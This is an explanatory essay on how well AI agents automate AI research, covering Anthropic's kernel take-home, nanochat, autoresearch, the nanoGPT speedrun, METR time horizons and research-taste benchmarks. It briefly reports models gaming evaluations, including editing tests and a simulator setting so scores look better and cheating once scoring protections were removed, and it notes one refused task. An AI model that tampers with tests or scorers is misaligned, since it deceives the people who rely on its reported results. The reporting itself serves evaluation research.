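| Paradigm | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Paradigm | Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Scores on the test depend on the search method as well as the model. OpenEvolve repeatedly picks an earlier program by fixed rules and asks the model to change it. In CORAL, the agents decide what to try, and they keep notes, past programs and reusable tools in a shared folder. A single agent that could not keep notes got no lower than 1,601 cycles. With four agents, two-thirds of the programs that set a new record built on another agent's program. All these results came from Opus 4.6, so the amount of training data can't explain the differences between them.

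AEvo adds a second agent that reviews the search from time to time and rewrites the first agent's instructions and tools. Working alone in Codex, GPT-5.4 stopped improving by the fourth round, much as Opus 4.5 had stopped at the memory limit. With AEvo, it was still improving at round 99, and 100 more rounds brought its solution down to 1,121 cycles. The first 100 rounds cost about $120, an average of $1.23 each.

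Fable 5 beat all of these results from a single prompt. It took four hours, twice the second version's limit, but its 999 cycles are 44% below the 1,790 that roughly matched the best two-hour applicant. Paradigm warns that its model results are single runs that others may not be able to repeat. These results also can't show whether AI has overtaken the best person, because Anthropic keeps that score secret. Qu and colleagues compare their results with the 1,363 cycles that Anthropic published, although *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* had already reported 1,218. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports that 1,158 cycles earned only 32nd place on a public leaderboard.

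Some later models may also have seen solutions in training. Anthropic asked people not to share them, but several have published detailed explanations. One of these, *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026), mentions the request and justifies publishing by saying that its score is too low to impress a recruiter. Contamination is a real possibility for Fable 5. It is least likely for Opus 4.6, which came out within weeks of the test. Qu and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 no internet access, so it could not look up the answers.

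Models also cheated. The day after the release, Anthropic warned that every first-day entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a model had changed the tests. In some cases, a model wrote code for several cores, got no improvement, and then changed the simulator's one-core setting, treating Anthropic's deliberate choice as a bug. When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections around AEvo's scoring program, cheating left two of three runs without a valid result.

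Hume ended his account by wondering how long the replacement would last. Anthropic does not appear to have published any later model's score on it, so outsiders can't tell whether people still do better than models. If the puzzles have stayed private, a model could not have learned the answers from other people's solutions, so its score would be better evidence of how models handle novel problems than the 999-cycle result.

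## Training code for small language models

Hume had to invent an odd instruction set to avoid Claude's training data. Three months earlier, Karpathy had argued that the code for building AI models was already unlike most of what models had seen. He had just released nanochat, his code for training a chatbot, and had written most of its about 8,000 lines by hand. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes him as saying that Claude Code and Codex were "net unhelpful" for the project.

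Nanochat is written mostly in Python, with a little Rust, and uses PyTorch. According to Willison, it covers every stage from splitting text into tokens to a web page for chatting with the finished model. Training for four hours on a rented machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's chips for AI training, costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a simple conversation. Python, PyTorch and most of the methods are common, so it isn't obvious why agents did badly.

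### The wrapper that Karpathy left out

Karpathy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. When eight GPUs (chips like the H100) train one model, each holds a copy of the model and processes different text. Each GPU then calculates gradients, the numbers that determine how to shift every parameter. The GPUs have to average their gradients before changing anything, or the eight copies would drift apart. Most PyTorch programs leave this to a standard wrapper. In simplified form:

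```python
model = DistributedDataParallel(model)
loss.backward()    # calculates gradients and averages them across GPUs
optimizer.step()   # changes the parameters
```

Karpathy didn't need the wrapper, so he put the averaging into the last step:

```python
loss.backward()    # calculates gradients separately on each GPU
optimizer.step()   # averages them across GPUs, then changes the parameters
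```

A programmer who had seen only the usual version might notice that the wrapper was missing and conclude that the GPUs were not synchronized. The models repeatedly suggested that Karpathy add the wrapper. They also called outdated functions and filled his code with error handling suited to a commercial product, which he didn't want.

Karpathy's explanation was that the models remembered the typical way of doing things too well. The model that called ndonnx's functions as if they were NumPy's may have made the same kind of mistake.

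Agents did help with nanochat's report-generating code, which is mostly boilerplate, and with a Rust version of its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Karpathy doesn't know Rust well and attributed the agents' success to the large amount of public Rust code. But he also had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to compare the two, so the Rust task was easy to check as well as common.

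### Karpathy's forecast

Based on this experience, Karpathy predicted that AI will automate AI research more slowly than its success with ordinary web applications suggests. He reasoned that agents are good at code that appears often on the internet, while people who build AI models are trying to write code that nobody has written before. He gave this as one reason for expecting slower AI progress than some other forecasters do.

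Patel objected that many of the methods in nanochat are in published papers, and perhaps in public repositories. He asked about rotary embeddings, a well-known way of encoding the order of words for a model. Karpathy replied that models have learned such methods but can't fit them into a particular repository, with its own style and assumptions.

This reply weakens the forecast because it means that nanochat's repository is unusual but its ideas are not. An agent can learn an unusual repository by reading it, as agents did when researchers disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified, although they needed many more steps. If the unusual repository is the obstacle, better agents could overcome it quickly. An agent can't look up an idea that nobody has published, so the forecast is stronger for research that depends on new ideas.

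### Autoresearch

In March 2026, five months after the interview, Karpathy let an agent work on a cut-down version of nanochat's training code, in a system he called autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found about 20 improvements.

The project has three important files. Karpathy writes the instructions in one. The agent may change the second, which has 630 lines of Python and trains a small model. The third prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must leave it alone. The agent then repeats these steps without supervision:

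1. It chooses a change to the training code, such as a different learning rate, which sets the size of each shift in the parameters.
2. It trains a new model from scratch for exactly five minutes.
3. The scoring program tests the model on text that it has not trained on.
4. If the score improved, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The score is the average number of bits per byte, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next byte a probability of one half would score 1, and one that always gave it a quarter would score 2. The measure doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so models with different vocabularies can be compared. The five-minute limit also makes the comparison fairer, since a design that learns more from each example but runs slowly gets through fewer examples.

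Only about one experiment in 35 led to an improvement. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, and the time needed to match GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80:

(2.02 − 1.80) / 2.02 = 11%.

At the end of January this had taken 3.04 hours, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison quotes. So the time had already fallen by a third before the agent made its changes, and the agent still found improvements.

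Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older searches were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. An agent can therefore try a wider range of changes, but both approaches try many variants and keep the best one, a method that worked before language models could program.

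### Tuning a program and writing one

Autoresearch doesn't show that the agents of March 2026 could have written nanochat. The agent started with a working program. It could change one thing at a time and got a score for each change within five minutes, so a bad idea wasted no more time than that. If the agent had misunderstood how Karpathy synchronised his GPUs, the run would have crashed or scored badly, and the agent would have discarded the change.

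When Karpathy wrote nanochat, he had no automatic way to score most of his decisions. He wanted code that was short, readable and easy for other people to modify, and no program measures those qualities. Thousands of lines of code also had to work together before he got a useful result. A mistake in data preparation might only make the final chatbot slightly worse, with nothing to indicate the cause.

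Agents had also improved. In February 2026 Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", which he credited to better quality and more persistence on long tasks. In April he wrote that the best agents could spend an hour restructuring a whole codebase. He repeated his argument that automatic checks make such work easy to train for, and added that AI companies put most of their staff on skills that business customers pay for. By June he was listing "giant research projects" among the things people could ask Claude Fable 5 to do.

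The later models may also have trained on nanochat, which had been public since October. By March, the task had changed, the models had improved, and the repository was no longer new. Nobody can say how much each change contributed to the better result without a trial in which the same agent both writes and tunes such a program.

The loop also works outside AI research. Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old Ruby program for filling in web page templates. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmark, although hundreds of programmers had already worked on it. One change stored the text forms of the numbers 0 to 999 so that the program didn't have to create them repeatedly. The project's 974 tests showed whether an optimisation had broken anything. Karpathy wrote that the method suits any measure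 that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute, such as training a smaller model.

Kahn reports that Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to work this way, with agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas on to larger ones. Karpathy acknowledged that the companies' training code is far longer than 630 lines, but called the remaining difficulty "just engineering". But a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and checking can cost millions of dollars, so the loop would be slower and more expensive for large models, the stage that matters most.

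### The nanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch has no comparable record of what people achieved on the same code. The nanoGPT speedrun has one. In this public contest, which Keller Jordan runs, people compete to train a model of GPT-2's smallest size, 124 million parameters, as fast as possible on eight H100s. They may change almost anything about the training. The run ends when the model's loss on unseen web text reaches 3.28, which means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of

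e^(−3.28) = 3.8%.

The contest began in May 2024 with a program that took 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times. Each record comes with its code and a description, so researchers can trace where the ideas came from.

In April 2026 METR, a research organisation best known for measuring the length of tasks AI can finish, sorted all 77 records by where their ideas came from, with the help of Claude Code. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or library, adapted ideas needed significant changes to existing work, and invented ideas began in the contest.

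| Origin | Example | Speed-up | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Switching to the Flash Attention 3 library | 6.7 times | 1.90 | 55% |
| Adapted | Connections between distant layers, borrowed from image models | 3.0 times | 1.10 | 32% |
| Invented | Muon, a new rule for turning gradients into parameter changes | 1.6 times | 0.47 | 14% |

The last two columns follow from METR's speed-ups. Speed-ups multiply: if one record halves the time and another makes the program 1.5 times as fast, together they make it three times as fast. Adding 6.7, 3.0 and 1.6 would therefore give a meaningless 11.3, while multiplying them gives about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

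ln 6.7 + ln 3.0 + ln 1.6 = 1.90 + 1.10 + 0.47 = 3.47.

Each share is one logarithm divided by 3.47. On this measure, 86% of the progress came from ideas that already existed somewhere.

If AI research at large companies is similar, this counts against Karpathy's forecast, because a model that could only apply and adapt published ideas could still do most of the work. But somebody had to invent each imported idea first, and the contest counts only the effort of importing it. For the field as a whole, invention must therefore account for much more than 14%.

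The figures also depend on the period measured. The contest started with an old recipe, so early entrants could apply years of published research. By January 2025 they had cut the training time to about 3 minutes, a 15-fold speedup, and only one of the first 20 records introduced a new method, Muon. Over the next 14 months training became only about twice as fast, and a third of the records introduced new methods. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) notes that many of the improvements from summer and autumn 2025 had not appeared outside the contest's repository.

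METR also rated how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas produced a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. One contributor made the program 30% faster mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a sophisticated but easy-to-use feature that PyTorch had just released.

### Four records with AI help

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), an early attempt to use the contest to test agents, turned past records into 19 tasks. Agents received the previous record's code and had to recreate the next improvement, sometimes with a description of it written like a research paper. They struggled even with detailed hints. This supports Karpathy's remark that models can learn a method and still be unable to fit it into a given program.

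Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official records credited an AI system along with a person. The times in the table come from the full list of records published in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Record | AI system | Main change | Seconds before and after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Communication between GPUs and links between layers | 159.4 to 157.5 | 1.2% |
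| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation merged into one | 106.9 to 105.9 | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | The order in which GPU code reads memory | 92.1 to 91.7 | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Learning rate and length of training texts | 91.0 to 89.8 | 1.3% |

Together the four records saved a little under 4%. METR rated all of them shallow or moderate, and all of them used imported or adapted ideas. While working on its record, Station found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

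METR warns against reading too much into only four records. Most recent human records were no deeper than these. A person shared the credit each time, and the developers didn't disclose how closely that person directed the system, how much computing it used or how many attempts failed. The record list also leaves out people's failed attempts. The ideas may also have been in the model's training data. A trick that speeds up a model of 124 million parameters may be useless for one a thousand times larger.

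### Ten thousand dollars per agent

In a later study, published in July, METR (2026) avoided some of these problems by running the agents itself. Each of six models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on model use and GPU time over five days. METR then reran every improvement many times, because training times and losses vary by chance between runs.

The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. For comparison, METR estimated from interviews with two of the contest's most successful contributors that a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a 4% gain.

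METR summarises such comparisons as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal gains. The agent is more cost-effective only below this budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain cost $1,000 of human work, the horizons would be $120 and $160, and if it cost $10,000, they would be $14,400 and $9,400. METR also considers its setup wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, though it doubts that a cheaper setup would have produced much larger gains.

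The agents mostly adjusted numbers in the existing program. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely combinations of the same few settings. For its best change, it timed each part of a training step, found that loading the data was slow, and rewrote that part. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one". He would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas but described them as mostly "fiddling with knobs", which helps little with other models. He rejected several as brittle, such as stopping the training as soon as the loss reached the target.

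The interviews help explain why such work is hard to automate by trial and error alone. Both contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and once an idea worked, the code was usually quick to write. One said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute". METR also had a model estimate the hours behind each record. By that estimate, an invented idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one. The estimate is rough and leaves out the work of the researchers who published the imported ideas.

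### Agents that count steps instead of seconds

Agents have done better on a separate track of the contest that fixes the model and the data. Participants may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) and related settings, and whoever reaches the same loss in the fewest training steps wins. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes letting Codex and Claude Code work on this track for two weeks in spring 2026, during which the agents made about 10,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990.

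The agents reached these results by testing and combining ideas that people had published. They could read other participants' submissions, and Opus took an important part of its final program, a method called Contra-Muon, from one of them. Opus found it only because the researchers had to restart the session, which made it fetch the latest submissions. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, sometimes because Claude had stopped and was waiting for instructions.

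Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. This result directly supports Karpathy's distinction between known and unwritten code, but it covers only two models and one short experiment, and most new ideas from people fail too.

In August, Prime Intellect repeated the test on 18 newer and older models, without internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs, some of which lasted more than a week. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human submission by then needed 2,600. The agents knew a better method existed but not what it was. The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

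| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days taken | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The last column divides the steps an agent saved by the steps that people had saved. For Fable 5 this is

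(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%.

The middle of the ranking is uncertain. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, so some models got more time than others. But the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

Differences in knowledge probably can't explain most of it either, because almost every model found the same successful ideas. The models differed in how they ran their experiments. Weaker ones abandoned an idea after a single run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost a useful method twice this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it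 tested pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Late in the run, retesting an earlier idea saved it 31 steps.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful components resembled published ones. Prime Intellect was surprised and could not tell whether the cause was the models or the contest, which rewards small, quick gains. The evidence fits the transfer explanation well. The agents had never seen a program that needed 2,726 steps, but they knew its parts and could work out by experiment how to combine them.

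### A record from a lookup table

In October 2026 Brunborg cut the time on the main track from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. That made the program six times as fast, a larger gain than all the records since January 2025 combined.

Models learn little from text that they see only a few times, yet much of the web consists of quotations, facts and stock phrases that recur only occasionally. During earlier speedruns, the machine's CPUs had been mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text. For each sequence of several tokens, the table lists the tokens that followed it. When the text reads "If you prick us, do we", the table can supply "not". The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

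The test text includes that speech from *The Merchant of Venice* and passages from *Moby-Dick*, each of which appears between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model trained without hints had a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 with hints. Most of the total gain came from more ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

METR has not classified this record, and it could be hard to classify. Counting which words follow which is one of the oldest methods in language modelling, and the previous record already used a related table, but nobody had used the method this way in the contest. The label matters because this record accounts for 30% of the contest's total progress on the logarithmic scale. Inventions' share of that progress would rise from 14% to at least 38% if the record counts as an invention, and could fall to 8%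 if it counts as an adaptation.

People and agents had been able to use the contest's automatic score since May 2024, and could have confirmed the value of the lookup table with it in under a minute. METR's agents started from a record that left the CPUs mostly idle. GPT-5.5 rewrote the CPU code to load data faster but didn't find another use for the CPUs.

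## AI research tasks measured in 2026

A speedrun entry requires writing code, making it faster, running experiments, choosing which ones are worth running, and deciding whether a result is real. The finishing time doesn't show which of these an agent is good at. Several groups measured these skills separately in 2026, and the results range from models that beat experts to models that do no better than chance.

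### Writing code

METR, which ran the speedrun study with $10,000 per agent, measures coding ability in time horizons. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than a person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

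1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks and 20% of the time on 8-hour tasks. Real results are lumpier. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

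In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. METR's fitted trend gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

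The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older task set had few long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same tenfold increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so growth from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

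METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares models with people who are new to the project, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can replace three days of an AI researcher's work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests.

Records from inside AI companies also support this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published data on their own AI use with an extrapolation of METR's trend. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The two kinds of estimate measure different things, and Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.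 But impossible tasks alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

Very large software tasks that a machine can easily check are at the other extreme. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the horizon for these between a month and several years as of March 2026. One counter-argument is that a large team could split many such tasks into short pieces without anyone needing to understand the whole, so a task that would take one person a year may be a collection of much shorter tasks.

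### Making code faster

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Later results on Anthropic's hiring test, which is also scored by a simple count, agree with this finding.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) covers a piece of AI research engineering, speeding up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed each of them eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight:

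8 / 4.4 = 1.8.

People in the pilot worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR's earlier trial, which did make that comparison, stopped giving reliable results. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial underestimated the benefit.

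### Choosing and running experiments

People who study AI research often call the ability to choose well "research taste". *TastyBench* splits it into strategic taste, choosing a problem, and tactical taste, choosing how to approach it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured tactical taste.

The evaluation uses eight new research tasks, such as selecting pre-training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each task was checked to confirm that no solution existed online. Two agents split the work in each run. The Researcher, the model under test, designs experiments and interprets the results but can't write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments on one H100 and reports back. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours overall.

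For comparison, 24 experts took the Researcher's role, at least two per task, with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Each was paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

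The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert reaches a score after 40 GPU hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, equivalent to matching 40 GPU hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. That average covers seven of the eight tasks because the model refused one. Its 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. On average, a run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

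Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, measured against the expert's final score and ignoring compute, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at reaching expert-quality results, while their progress beyond that point has been steadier.

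Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it only directed the Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, so running the experiments was not the obstacle. Having Opus 4.8 do both jobs also cost about half as much.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result mattered. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Weaker models made a similar mistake in the speedrun by dropping ideas after one bad run.

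Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score before anyone ran it, since a researcher who can predict the score doesn't need to run the experiment. The models received the task, a description of the experiment and the run's earlier scores. By late 2026, they had closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in about October 2030.

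### Judging ideas and results

In TasteVal a score eventually shows who was right. Other studies test judgement where no such score exists.

Anthropic published TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) in August 2026. Experienced researchers compared pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 and chose the one they preferred in each. The benchmark kept 92 pairs on which people tended to agree. The best model chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

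With 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The standard error for a guesser is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) = 5.2 percentage points,

so someone tossing a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one below it. The small sample makes it unsafe to conclude that models are getting worse, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement in TasteVal.

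The human figure also has a weakness, because the researchers agreed more often than chance only after talking to each other, an opportunity the models didn't get. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* confirmed this, but argued that giving a model more time to reason is a fairer way to vary its resources. Jaffe and Sherburn object that TASTE measures agreement with experts' preferences without testing which proposals would have worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally be right.

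Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested AI models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have caught these problems. The results reflect one institute's tasks and standards, and the tasks are closer to policy research than to building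 models.

METR's November tests also covered judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

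### When someone supplies the score

Research looks much easier to automate once a person has expressed the goal as a number. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) show this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents at Anthropic doing alignment research, the work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

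The failures in the title are "well-characterized," meaning that somebody had already defined each one precisely enough to measure, whereas the proposals in TASTE leave open what success would look like. In the same month, models did better than experienced researchers at reducing known failures and worse at choosing between proposals. Both tasks belong to AI safety research, so the field's rarity in training data can't explain the difference.

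### Research speed at Anthropic

AI has sped up research despite its weak judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research and development, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

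Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is mostly benchmark scores, which may exaggerate progress on research as a whole. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where machines can easily check answers.

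Research could double in speed while people still make most of the difficult judgements. Suppose people do a share *s* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest instantly. Research then runs 1/*s* times as fast, so AI needs to take over only half of the work to double the speed. The parts that AI does badly matter more as the others get faster. If judgement takes a tenth of researchers' time and never speeds up, research can't run more than ten times as fast. This simple model ignores computing power, which also limits the pace.

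### Rarity or the lack of a score

Models are strong at coding, optimisation and experiments with a clear score, but weak at judging ideas. Two explanations predict this pattern. Public code and papers contain few failed experiments, private discussions or rejected proposals, so models train on far more finished research than examples of people deciding what to do. Judgement also lacks an automatic score, so developers can't easily train it by trial and error. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* makes both points in a single sentence, as many people do. Tasks with many examples but no automatic score, or the reverse, help tell the explanations apart. The last column below is a rough judgement because nobody has counted the examples.

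| Task | Result | Automatic score | Public examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's coding and optimisation tasks | Models usually match or beat skilled people | Yes | Many |
| TasteVal | Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert | Yes | Known methods, unpublished tasks |
| Reducing measured alignment failures | Agents beat ideas from 28 researchers | Yes | Few |
| Designing AI evaluations | METR staff found none useful | No | Many published benchmarks |
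| Scoring philosophical arguments | Models do worse than people | No | Much philosophy, few graded arguments |
| Choosing between safety proposals | 60%, against 77% for people | No | Few |

The results follow the third column more closely than the fourth. Philosophy is one of the most written-about subjects, and researchers publish new AI benchmarks constantly, yet models did badly at both tasks. Frequency can still partly explain this if we count something narrower, such as graded arguments or rejected benchmark designs, which are rare. But frequency is not much use for forecasting if people can choose what to count after seeing the result.

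Jaffe and Sherburn ran a test closer to a controlled experiment. For four of their tasks, they gave the Researcher no validation data or scores and said only that a hidden score existed. This removed the feedback without changing how rare the tasks were. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. These drops support the checkability explanation, but with only four tasks, neither is statistically significant. The experts whose results served as the baseline still had their scores, so the drops exaggerate how far models would trail people under equal conditions. The test also removed feedback only while the model was working, and the model had already practiced on scored tasks in training.

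When working without a score, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5 both built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often picked public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. Working without a score depends partly on building a good substitute, and newer models seem better at this.

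### The case that rarity will delay automation

Karpathy's forecast for nanochat can be extended to AI research in general, which has few public examples. The most valuable research happens inside a few companies that publish little of their code. Papers mostly report what worked, so public text rarely records the failures that teach researchers what to avoid, and it contains no examples of unpublished ideas. If models learn what they have often seen, they should automate ordinary software long before the research that improves them, and AI progress should speed up later than the coding benchmarks suggest.

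TasteVal gives this argument some support. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 model-submitted solutions by novelty. None contained a component that was absent from the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. But the experts' solutions contained no such component either. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% changed a component. These tasks may therefore reward recombination, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether models can invent.

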